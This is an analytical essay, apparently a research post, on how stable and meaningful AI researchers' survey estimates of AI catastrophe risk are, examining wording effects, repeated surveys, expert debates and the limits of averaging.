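|---|---|---|
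| A | 1% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 5% |
| C | 5% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 1% |
| E | 30% | 2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |

Everyone changed their answer, most of them drastically, but the median stayed at 5% and the mean at 9.6%.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that a group's forecast can also change only because different people are forecasting. This may explain some of the rise in ESPAI's general median from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, since AI Impacts drew the two samples from different years of publications.

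### The same people, asked again

The most direct evidence on AI researchers comes from Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In 2019 they surveyed a new sample of NeurIPS and ICML authors and wrote to all 352 people who had answered the first ESPAI in 2016, of whom 84 replied.

Across both groups, 373 people answered the five-outcome question, giving "extremely bad" a mean probability of 7% and a median of 2%. The median was 5% in the 2016 and 2022 waves, so even the group's answer was not perfectly steady. The new sample also saw a less demanding definition of machine intelligence, which required machines to outperform the median worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks. Some respondents may have considered such machines less dangerous.

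Sixty-eight people answered the five-outcome question in both years. Zhang and colleagues turned each person's probabilities into a score between −2 and 2:

score = 2 × P(extremely good) + P(on balance good) − P(on balance bad) − 2 × P(extremely bad)

The average score was 0.478 in 2016, and by 2019 it had fallen by only 0.006. The individual scores moved much more. The standard error of the average change was 0.092, and multiplying it by the square root of the number of people gives the standard deviation of the individual changes:

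0.092 × √68 ≈ 0.76

By the same calculation, the 2016 scores had a standard deviation of 0.71. One person's score therefore typically changed over three years by about three-quarters as much as two people's scores differed in the first place. If the scores were equally spread out in 2019, the correlation between a person's two scores was

1 − 0.76² / (2 × 0.71²) ≈ 0.43

A correlation of 1 would mean everyone kept their place relative to the others, and 0 would mean the first answer did not help predict the second. With only 68 people, the true correlation could be from about 0.2 to 0.6. So these researchers were not answering at random, but many gave substantially different answers the second time.

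Some researchers may have changed their minds for good reasons, since a lot happened in AI between 2016 and 2019. But they all lived through the same events, and if those events had caused most of the changes, I would expect more of the changes to go in the same direction, whereas they cancelled out almost exactly. The score also combines all five outcomes, so a researcher could have moved probability from "good" to "neutral" without changing their estimate for "extremely bad".

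Zhang and colleagues also matched the HLMI forecasts of 49 people who had the same question format in both years. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | People | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 27 | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 27 | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 27 | 97 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 22 | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years | 22 | 10% | 4% |
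| Chance within 40 years | 22 | 22% | 10% |

Together, these forecasts put the 50% date at 2062 in 2016 and at 2076 in 2019, a shift that could easily be due to chance. People who were asked for probabilities gave lower ones in 2019, although an unchanged view would have produced slightly higher ones, because "within 20 years" then meant by 2039 instead of 2036. Chance alone would produce a change that large about 3% of the time. People who were asked for years barely changed as a group, and their median year for a 50% chance moved a few years earlier. A real shift in opinion should have appeared in both formats, so the movement may be mostly noise, though it is hard to be sure with samples of 22 and 27 people.

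Here too, the medians stayed stable while individual answers changed a lot. The median answer for a 90% chance went from 97 to 100 years, while the mean fell from about 11,300 years to 625. At least one of the 27 people must have shortened their answer by more than 10,000 years, though that person may have meant "practically never" both times.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since built the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has repeatedly surveyed the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that this design may help separate real changes of mind from noise. LEAP repeated a question for the first time in spring 2026, nine months after first asking it. The question was how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade",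 such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 levels, though there was again a good deal of movement in both directions. The 74% is also weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because if forecasts had a standard deviation of one level, two unrelated answers would fall within a level of each other about half the time.

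This question was not about catastrophe, which LEAP asked about in its next wave, in May and June 2026. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives no earlier answers from the same people to compare. The median expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. An expert whose expectations changed from slow to rapid progress between two surveys would therefore have a good reason to raise her estimate fivefold. To tell such changes from noise, the institute would have to ask about both progress and catastrophe each time.

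### Months of argument

If people hold their estimates loosely, a good opposing argument should change them. The XPT tested this in 2022 with 169 participants. For four months, experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity, with incentives to forecast well and to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's estimates.

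Scott Alexander, writing about the result in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought the participants might not have engaged enough. Many had perhaps never seen the arguments about AI extinction, and they had to deal with a dozen other questions at the same time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's next project makes that explanation less likely. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls only about AI. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives each group's median estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe before 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that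 keeps the human population tiny or extremely poor for at least a million years.

| Group | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's estimate of catastrophe was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

These medians also don't show some individual changes. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4. At least some of the change in those three estimates therefore came from the news rather than the debate.

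Each group's median changed by a fifth over eight weeks of argument. Adding a few words that named loss of control raised researchers' mean answer in ESPAI by the same proportion, though the comparison is loose because the people and the questions differed. Both changes are far smaller than the nearly millionfold drop in college graduates' estimates when they were shown examples of rare events and asked for odds.

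### An hour with an audience

People who know less about the subject seem to change their views more easily. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Attendees estimated the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, matches the two sets of answers for 89 people.

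The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. About 61% of people chose the same range both times. The table groups the audience by how much they said they had already heard or read about the arguments, and leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
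| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, people's estimates did not depend significantly on their familiarity with the subject. A survey taken only then would have missed how much more easily some people would change their answers than others. Similarly, ESPAI respondents who had thought little about AI's effects gave the same 5% median as the whole sample, but their answers may be easier to change.

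But the pattern doesn't prove that newcomers had unformed views. Someone who has already heard the case for AI risk learns less from hearing it again, so they have less reason to change their view. The newcomers may have had a rough view and sensibly revised it in response to new arguments.

The study's self-selected audience may have felt some pressure to agree with Soares after listening to him, even in an anonymous poll. The wide answer ranges also hide smaller changes. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answer, which is too few to show that experts react differently. Soares also had an interest in the result, as both speaker and co-author.

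### Settled views or commitment to a number

People who barely change their estimates after months of debate may have had settled views from the start. Or they may have become attached to a number because they had stated it and then argued for it. In that case, someone could keep even a made-up estimate through eight weeks of criticism.

The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration seem to have had a coherent view behind their estimates. Their median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, the skeptics' median was 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. These answers are consistent with the skeptics' general view that the world changes slowly, which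 gives them a reason to put a low probability on catastrophe by 2100 and a much higher one on serious harm eventually.

People can hold a coherent outlook partly out of loyalty to their group. For each group, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence, but they don't rule out that participants were deferring to their group. They also recruited people who already disagreed strongly, and such people are probably less likely to change their views than the average researcher.

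Adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't favor either explanation, because scholars who have built a theory usually have both a considered view and a reputation to protect. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

Experts may also give the same number after a debate because they are unsure of their own estimates. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts accounted for roughly half of the total variation across the panel's questions, and disagreement between experts for the other half. An expert with an imprecise estimate can hear a fairly good argument, shift her range slightly, and still write 5%.

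To test whether commitment to an early estimate contributes to disagreement, debate organizers could ask a random half of the participants for estimates both before and after the debate, and the other half only after. If the final estimates varied more among those asked twice, commitment would explain part of their disagreement. The Harvard event came close to this design by accident, because 24 people completed only the second survey, but they were not a random group.

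Zhang and colleagues' panel is the better guide to ESPAI's respondents, who answer within minutes and don't have to defend a number to anyone. After three years, few of the panel's members can have remembered their exact answers, so commitment to a number is unlikely to explain the consistency they did show. But the long gap also gave them time to change their minds. AI Impacts could reduce that problem by surveying some respondents again after a month, asking half of them the same extinction question and the other half a different version. Changes in the first group would show how much answers vary under the same wording, and any additional changes in the second would show how much the wording contributes.

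## What sensitivity to wording is evidence of

A change in wording can change survey answers for at least four reasons. Respondents may have had no view and made one up. They may have had relevant beliefs but no number, and built one from whatever the question brought to mind. They may have had an imprecise estimate, and the wording affected only which number within its range they gave. Or they may have understood correctly that the two questions ask about different things.

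Researchers who had no estimate before the survey have unformed views, whether they make up a number or work one out from their beliefs. But a number based on their beliefs still carries information about what they think of AI, while a made-up one carries almost none, so it matters which is more common among researchers.

### Answers from people with no view

Philip Converse proposed the no-view explanation in 1964, after finding that Americans often changed their answers to the same policy question from one interview to the next. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) summarize his argument that many people have no meaningful attitude on an issue but politely choose one of the options anyway, almost at random. They also report that when interviewers asked the same Americans about relations with Russia and about government services in January and June 1980,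 only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times. About 30% would have done so by chance.

Converse thought that on some issues the public splits into people whose opinions never change and people who answer at random. If a share s of people repeat their answer exactly, and everyone else draws a new answer at random from the same distribution, the correlation between two rounds of a survey is s. Under this model, the correlation of about 0.43 between AI researchers' 2016 and 2019 answers on AI's long-run impact would mean that about 43% had a firm view and 57% had none. But it would also mean that about 43% gave exactly the same score three years apart. That seems unlikely when each score combined five percentages, so a strict split probably doesn't describe AI researchers.

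Random answers also can't explain why estimates differ between wordings, because people who ignored the question would not give higher estimates when it named loss of control. Unformed views are a better explanation if people without a view take their cue from the wording because they have nothing else to base an answer on. In that case, wording should have large effects on them and almost none on people with a view.

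### Answers built on the spot

Zaller and Feldman think most people hold conflicting considerations, meaning reasons to favor one side or the other, and answer a question by averaging the ones that come to mind. Those depend partly on chance and partly on what the person has just been thinking about, including the question itself. So they reject the idea that people either have an attitude or don't.

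One teacher in their data strongly supported more government spending in May, because schools badly needed the money. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts, because the government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. Both answers reflected beliefs the teacher held. Earlier questions can also change people's answers. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to allow communist reporters into the United States. Interviewers first asked another group whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favored, and 73% were then willing to admit Russian ones.

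This theory is about policy opinions, but it is easy to adapt to probabilities. Suppose k thoughts about AI come to a researcher's mind, and together they point to an average risk of m. The wording then adds one more thought, which points to a risk of w:

answer = (k × m + w) / (k + 1)

Suppose a researcher answers by averaging the probabilities suggested by each thought that comes to mind. If her own thoughts each suggest 10%, and the words "human inability to control" bring up a scenario that suggests 40%, she answers 20% when she has two thoughts of her own and 13% when she has nine. Knowing more about the subject therefore reduces the effect of the wording without removing it.

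People can also change their answers often and still have a clear leaning. Zaller and Feldman imagine a person for whom 80% of considerations favor the liberal side of an issue. If she bases each answer on a single consideration drawn at random, she gives the same answer in two interviews only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If she goes with the majority of three considerations, the figure rises to 81%. Because her answers vary around a stable average, answers four years apart match as well as answers two years apart, which is one of the patterns Converse used as evidence for his own theory.

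In the 1987 pilot study of the National Election Studies, respondents described in their own words what came to mind about three policy questions. Depending on the issue, 36% to 48% of those asked immediately after answering showed some sign of ambivalence, compared with about 75% of those asked to stop and think before answering. The most politically aware respondents also had more to say. On government services, they averaged 4.7 comments, compared with 2.3 for the least aware.

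Political awareness seems to reduce random variation in answers more than it reduces the effects of wording. Zaller and Feldman cite two studies in which politically informed people's answers varied less by chance. But they also cite research in which seemingly irrelevant features of a survey influenced all types of respondents, including sophisticated ones. In one study they describe, by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues, earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it very important. Other people's answers didn't shift at all. The no-view explanation doesn't easily account for this, because people who consider an issue very important have usually thought about it.

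Some of this should carry over to AI researchers, who can easily believe both that AI companies are careless and that predictions of doom have a poor record. Similarly, Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes two decades of research suggesting that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. Unlike a preference, a probability can turn out to be badly wrong, but a researcher who has never estimated the risk of catastrophe still has to construct her answer.

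The theory doesn't cover every kind of opinion, however. Zaller later wrote that his model of how people sample from their considerations "remains sound", but that his book on the subject understated the force of opinions that political elites can't easily shape. He added that people may be unable to express such opinions in a survey. A researcher could likewise have a firm sense that AI is dangerous, or that it isn't, and still not know how to turn it into a percentage.

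### Imprecise estimates and real differences

Other political scientists thought Converse had underestimated how many people have opinions. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 to argue against the claim that only 20% to 30% of the public had true attitudes. On its definition, a person can hold an attitude and still give different answers over time, so a changed answer needn't mean that the person has no attitude or answers at random.

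An imprecise estimate of catastrophe works the same way. The wording may move a researcher's answer within her range, but not far outside it. If a survey asked for the lowest and highest numbers she finds plausible, she should give roughly the same range under both wordings. Experience wouldn't necessarily narrow that range, because nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, and studying the arguments may reveal new reasons for doubt on both sides.

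If two questions differ in meaning, people who understand them should give different answers even when they see the questions side by side. The people who know most about the subject may show the largest gap, because they notice distinctions that others miss. Several AI safety specialists drew such distinctions when they explained why they had given two causes of disaster different probabilities. Under the subset rule, though, a difference in meaning can explain the gap for ESPAI's loss-of-control question only if respondents read at least one of the questions differently than AI Impacts intended.

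| Explanation | Effect of wording | Same question a month later | Role of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| No view | large, following whatever cue the wording gives | almost unrelated to the first answer | people with a view show almost no effect |
| Built on the spot | depends on which thoughts the wording brings up | varies around a stable average | effect shrinks but remains |
| Imprecise estimate | stays within the person's range | varies within the same range | matters only if it narrows the range |
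| Real difference in meaning | matches the difference in meaning | about the same | effect stays the same or grows |

The evidence fits AI researchers forming answers on the spot or having imprecise estimates better than it fits their having no view. Naming loss of control in the question raised the mean catastrophe estimate by about three percentage points, a smaller change than we would expect if most respondents had only the wording to guide them. Researchers' answers about AI's long-run impact were also moderately correlated over three years. But neither result rules out that a large minority have no view.

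### Experts whom wording influences

Wording affects experts in several professions, including some whose knowledge nobody doubts. The frame gaps in ESPAI are therefore weaker evidence that AI researchers don't know their subject than they would be if wording affected only people who lack expertise.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed experienced mechanics a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might not start into branches, such as a weak battery, a faulty ignition system, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged in each branch. Another group of mechanics saw a version with three of the main branches missing. They should have counted all the cars from the missing branches under "all other problems", but they added only half that number and spread the rest over the other branches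 they could see. People who weren't mechanics overlooked even more of what was missing.

ESPAI's general extinction question is like a diagram with no branches, and its loss-of-control question is like a diagram with one, so even people who know a lot about AI may give a higher answer to the second. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when the diagram split it in two, much as partition dependence would suggest.

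The mechanics may not all have made a mistake, though. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three possible causes of the effect: availability (a mechanic might not think of the missing problems), ambiguity (he might be unsure which branch a problem belongs to) and credibility (he might trust that whoever drew the diagram had included everything important). Trusting the diagram is reasonable if its author seems knowledgeable. Similarly, an AI researcher who reads about "human inability to control" AI systems might take the wording as evidence that the survey's authors take this route seriously, and raise her estimate a little.

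Doctors' choices have shown an effect that is hard to justify by any such inference. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil et al. asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic conditions to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some people saw the probability of living and others saw the probability of dying, although either number implies the other. In all three groups, including the physicians, surgery was substantially more attractive compared with radiation when the numbers were about living.

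Experts can also be inconsistent when nothing about the question changes. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which 27 general practitioners read 45 patient descriptions and estimated each patient's probability of heart failure. Five of the patients appeared twice. The doctor's two estimates differed by at most 10 percentage points in 62% of these repeated cases, by 11 to 20 points in 25%, and by more than 20 points in 13%. A ten-point difference means less around 50% than around 5%, so these results are only loosely comparable to catastrophe estimates. But a doctor whose estimate for the same patient moves from 45% to 60% still has some view about heart failure.

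None of these studies shows what share of the experts were influenced by wording. Different groups of mechanics and physicians saw different versions, so the results are group averages, which would look the same whether everyone shifted moderately or a few people shifted a lot. The published examples may also be unusually striking. And a mechanic can be excellent at repairing cars without ever having counted how often each fault occurs, so the mechanics may have been forming their numbers on the spot too. The studies therefore show that people with real expertise can give unstable numbers, but not that they had stable numbers in mind.

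AI researchers also differ from mechanics in the feedback they get. A mechanic finds out within hours whether a repair worked, and Mellers and colleagues note that experts predict better when they get regular, clear feedback and repeated chances to learn. Meteorologists and professional bridge players are examples. No AI researcher has had such feedback about human extinction. The mechanics' insensitivity to missing branches casts little doubt on their expertise, because there is plenty of other evidence for it. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no track record to weigh against the wording effects.

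### Whether consistent people are more skilled

Some psychologists treat consistency as a sign of skill, which would make the frame gaps more worrying. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a way to measure expertise when nobody knows the right answers. They argued that an expert must respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. Their index, named CWS after themselves and the statistician William Cochran, is a ratio:

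CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is the variance between a person's answers to different cases, and inconsistency is the variance between her answers to the same case on different occasions. The table applies the index to three invented researchers, who each estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe within 10, 50 and 100 years, then answer the same questions again a month later.

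| Researcher | First answers | A month later | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1%, 5%, 10% | 3%, 5%, 14% | 15.8 |
| B | 5%, 10%, 20% | 20%, 5%, 10% | 0.5 |
| C | 5%, 5%, 5% | 5%, 5%, 5% | undefined (0/0) |

Researcher B's first answers look sensible, and the problem shows only in the second round. Researcher C would do best on a test of stability alone, but gives the same number for every question, as might someone who writes 5% for anything that seems unlikely. C gets no credit on the index because it also requires discrimination between questions.

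Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested the index on tasks with known right answers. Twelve experienced golfers putted from nine locations, and their ranking on the index correlated at 0.68 with their ranking for accuracy. For 20 students doing mental arithmetic under time pressure, the correlation was 0.46. These results are encouraging, but the samples are small, and with 12 golfers the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. In an earlier simulation of air traffic control, scores on the index rose with training and fell as the number of planes increased.

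A high score still doesn't guarantee good answers, and Weiss and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for expertise. A golfer who always putts a foot to the left of the hole would score well. Both sides of the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate about AI risk might too, because each held steadily to its estimates, even though the two sides were more than a hundredfold apart. The arithmetic experiment also measured another kind of coherence, how closely a student's answers followed the pattern that addition or multiplication should produce. This measure didn't correlate with accuracy at all, so whether coherence is a sign of skill depends on which kind is measured.

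Mellers and colleagues tested whether superforecasters, whom forecasting tournaments had identified by their accuracy, were also more consistent and coherent. Their first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates. In one task, participants put numbers on words such as "likely" and "doubtful" in statements about different events. A consistent person gives "likely" about the same number whether the statement concerns a North Korean missile launch or China's economic growth. Other tasks tested whether people followed the rules of probability, for example when choosing which medical test would be most informative.

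The superforecasters did as well as or better than the other groups on these tests. Accuracy and coherence may therefore share a cause, but it isn't clear what. The superforecasters had worked in teams, while the regular forecasters had worked alone and had no training in probabilistic reasoning. Practice or teamwork could explain part of the difference.

Most earlier studies that Mellers and colleagues review found only weak links between coherence and accuracy. But the review also cites several in which researchers tested people's coherence and gave more weight to the more coherent people when averaging forecasts. In some cases, the weighted average was more than 30% more accurate than a simple average. Both findings can be true. If a few people give wildly incoherent answers, reducing their influence can improve the average a lot, even if coherence is a poor guide to who is most accurate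 among the rest.

Mellers and colleagues also scored people as more consistent if they gave narrower ranges for what a word such as "likely" could mean. That makes sense for word meanings but would be a poor standard for catastrophe estimates, because a range of 1% to 20% may describe the evidence better than one of 4% to 6%.

### How far a wording effect shifts the odds

One of the probability puzzles that Mellers and colleagues used also shows how to weigh an imperfect sign. Suppose 1% of 40-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't. Among 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it will test positive. A woman with a positive result therefore has only a 7.8% chance of having cancer. The result raises her odds about eightfold (80/9.6), but they were low to begin with.

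The same calculation works for sensitivity to wording, with an unformed view in place of the disease:

odds after = odds before × P(answer changes, if she had no estimate) / P(answer changes, if she had one)

Nobody knows these probabilities, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose half of all researchers had no estimate before the survey, and different wording would noticeably change the answers of 90% of those researchers. The table shows how much a critic could learn by testing one researcher with both wordings. The first column gives the share whose answers would also change among researchers who had an estimate, even an imprecise one.

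| Answers change among those with an estimate | Chance she had none, if her answer changes | Chance she had none, if it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 40% | 69% | 14% |
| 70% | 56% | 25% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

The studies of mechanics and physicians make it hard to believe that wording rarely changes the answers of people who have an estimate. If that were true, a changed answer would be nearly conclusive evidence of an unformed view. But if 70% of people with an estimate are also sensitive to wording, a changed answer raises the chance of an unformed view only from 50% to 56%, while an unchanged answer lowers it to 25%. Critics and defenders of the survey could therefore learn more from researchers whose answers stay the same than from those whose answers change.

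Even that depends on how people without an estimate behave. Some of them may act like researcher C and write 5% every time. If 30% of people without an estimate, rather than 10%, gave unchanged answers, then neither a changed nor an unchanged answer would shift the odds in the 70% case.

The size of the change matters too. Suppose a small difference in wording would move 30% of people without an estimate, but only 5% of people with one, from 2% to 50%. Seeing that jump would multiply the odds of an unformed view by six, which would raise a 50% chance to 86%. A move from 5% to 10% is much weaker evidence, because an imprecise estimate and heaping on round numbers can easily produce it.

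ESPAI shows several wording effects, which together are stronger evidence of unformed views than any one alone. If five independent tests each multiplied the odds by 90/70, together they would raise the chance that views are unformed from 50% to 78%. But someone whose answer changes with one wording is probably more sensitive to others as well, so the tests are not independent and each one adds less than the one before. ESPAI's largest wording effects are also on estimates of timing, which makes them weaker evidence about catastrophe estimates.

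ESPAI's evidence on the extinction questions is weaker than the table suggests, because it is only a 3.2-point gap between the averages of two groups. Naming loss of control would produce that gap if it raised the estimates of 16% of the group by 20 points and had no effect on the rest. The other 84% could have had firm estimates, or could have written 5% out of habit.

The starting odds therefore matter more than the frame gap. The best information about them is how much thought researchers say they have given the subject. But researchers who say they have thought enough to have their own views may not know how easily their number would change. In Zaller and Feldman's data, how much people's comments conflicted within one interview barely predicted whether they would change their answer in the next, and the teacher who reversed position on spending sounded sure both times.

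### Results that would tell the explanations apart

AI Impacts could repeat the survey after a month, with new wording for half of the respondents. This would separate the explanations much better if each survey also asked respondents for the lowest and highest numbers they find plausible, and for the thoughts that came to mind while answering. Repeated questions take up a lot of people's time, as Lee (2012) notes about consistency-based tests of expertise, so a few hundred volunteers are more realistic than the whole sample.

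If many respondents have no view, their two answers should be almost unrelated even when the wording stays the same. Respondents should also fall into two distinct groups, those who repeat their number almost exactly and those who give a completely different one. The people who repeat it should mostly be those who had thought about the subject before, and changing the wording should have little effect on them.

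If people build their estimates on the spot, those estimates should match the thoughts they report. In the 1987 pilot study, the correlation between people's comments and their answers averaged about 0.7 when interviewers asked for comments just after the answer, and about 0.4 when they asked just before. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the difference to coding errors, and acknowledge that such correlations don't prove that the thoughts caused the answers. People who comment afterwards may also be justifying their answers. AI Impacts should therefore ask some respondents for their thoughts first.

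A researcher who already had an estimate may answer from memory. The psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park argued that people often recall a judgment they made earlier, which needn't match their current thoughts. Someone who lists three reasons not to worry and then answers 20% may be reporting a number she settled on two years ago. If researchers' answers were stable but only weakly related to the thoughts they listed, that would be evidence that they already had estimates.

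Respondents' ranges would be the most useful evidence of whether imprecision explains a change in their estimates. If a person answers 5% with a range of 1–20%, and a month later answers 10% with nearly the same range, AI Impacts can infer very little from the change about whether she has a view. But if her range moves from 1–10% to 20–60% because the second question names loss of control, imprecision can't explain the change.

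To test for a real difference in meaning, AI Impacts could end the second survey by showing everyone both questions and asking whether they want to revise their answers. Anyone who keeps a higher number for loss of control could then explain why. If she doesn't attribute every failure of control to "AI advances", her answers were consistent, and she answered a different question from the one AI Impacts meant to ask.

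## What a survey median can be used for

Even if many researchers made up a number on the spot, the average of their answers could still be close to the truth. Grace and colleagues point out that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other fields. But averaging cancels only errors that differ from person to person, and a question's wording can push everyone's answer in the same direction.

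### What averaging removes

Suppose the available evidence supports some particular probability of catastrophe, though nobody knows what it is. A researcher's answer can miss it because of a shared bias, which moves everyone's answer by the same amount, and because of a personal error, which is too high for some people, too low for others, and zero on average. If b is the shared bias, s² is the variance of the personal errors and n is the number of people, then

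expected squared error of the mean = b² + s²/n

Only the last term shrinks as more people answer. The general extinction question in 2023 had 1,321 answers with a standard deviation of 23 points, so this term is 23²/1,321 ≈ 0.4. Its square root, the sampling error, is about 0.6 points. The table gives the typical error of the mean, in percentage points, from sampling error and shared bias combined.

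| People answering | No shared bias | Shared bias of 3 points | Shared bias of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 10.3 |
| 1,321 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 10.0 |

If everyone's answer is 10 points too high, surveying 10,000 people instead of 25 improves the mean by only one point.

The formula also shows how inaccurate individuals can produce a good average. The AI Impacts *FAQ* acknowledges that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average, because their predictions vary so widely, but adds that this doesn't show how accurate their combined judgment is. If the researchers shared a bias of 3 points, a single researcher's typical error would be about 23 points, while the mean of all 1,321 estimates would be off by about 3.

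The shared bias is hard to measure, but the 2023 results put a rough lower limit on it for at least one question. The means for the four catastrophe questions ran from 9% to 19.4%, a range more than 16 times the sampling error. Part of that range reflects differences in the events covered. The hundred-year question excludes later catastrophes, so its mean should be lower than the general question's. But the five-outcome question should have had a mean at least as high as the general question's, and its mean was 7.2 points lower. If that expectation is right, the biases of these two questions differ by at least 7.2 points, so at least one question must be off by 3.6 points or more, nearly six times the sampling error. The data don't show which question is off or in which direction.

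AI Impacts tries to reduce the problem by asking about the same topic in several ways. Averaging over wordings reduces a bias specific to one wording, such as the effect of naming loss of control, but not a bias shared by all of them. Comparing wordings can't reveal a shared bias either, because subtracting one question's mean from another's cancels it out. A shared bias could come from the percentage format, earlier questions in the survey, or the kind of person who becomes an AI researcher.

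Language models are an extreme example of low sampling error without independent judgment. When Kauk asked 241 models ESPAI's general question in November 2026, their median answer was 10% and their standard deviation only 4.6 points. The formula gives their mean a sampling error of 0.3 points, half that of the researchers' mean. But 18% of the models' explanations cited surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks it unlikely that the models judged the risk independently. If they all repeat what people have published, a thousand more models would add almost no information about the risk. The newer models' estimates were no higher or lower on average than the older models', but they agreed more closely, which may only mean that the newer models learned from more of the same text.

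Individual errors don't cancel out when estimates are near zero, because a researcher who believes the risk is 1% can overstate it by 49 points but can't understate it by more than one. If 95% of a group answered 1% and the other 5% carelessly wrote 50%, the mean would be about 3.5%, while the median would stay at 1%. This is a good reason to report the median, though it doesn't correct for a bias that moves most people's answers.

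### Whether 5% is a lower bound

In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts claims only that the median researcher puts the total risk at 5% or more, not that 5% is the true risk. The claim is based on the group asked only about the next hundred years, which already had a median of 5%.

This inference assumes that researchers' answers are coherent, but the higher median for the loss-of-control question casts doubt on that. Answers to a narrower question don't give a lower bound for a wider one if the narrower question's wording inflates them, as mentioning an earthquake did in Tversky and Kahneman's flood experiment.

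AI Impacts could give up the assumption of coherence and rely on the general question, which also had a median of 5%. The narrower questions would then serve only as a check on that result, and they wouldn't reveal a bias common to all the wordings. If the median researcher believed the risk was 1%, and something about answering in percentages raised that to 5% every time, the results would look the same. The surveys therefore show that the median answer is at least 5% under all of ESPAI's wordings, but not that the median researcher held that belief beforehand. Outside ESPAI, Zhang and colleagues found a lower median of 2% on the five-outcome question in 2019.

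The median could also be too high if less concerned people were less likely to answer. AI Impacts calculated the effect of the least concerned 5% of participants quitting before the end, and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipping the direct extinction question. The median would still be 5%, because so many people gave that answer.

That calculation covers only people who started the survey, and 85% of those AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not. On the five-outcome question, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 5%. The median for everyone contacted would fall below 5% if the share among those who didn't respond was less than about 48.6%:

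(15% × 57.8%) + (85% × 48.6%) ≈ 50%

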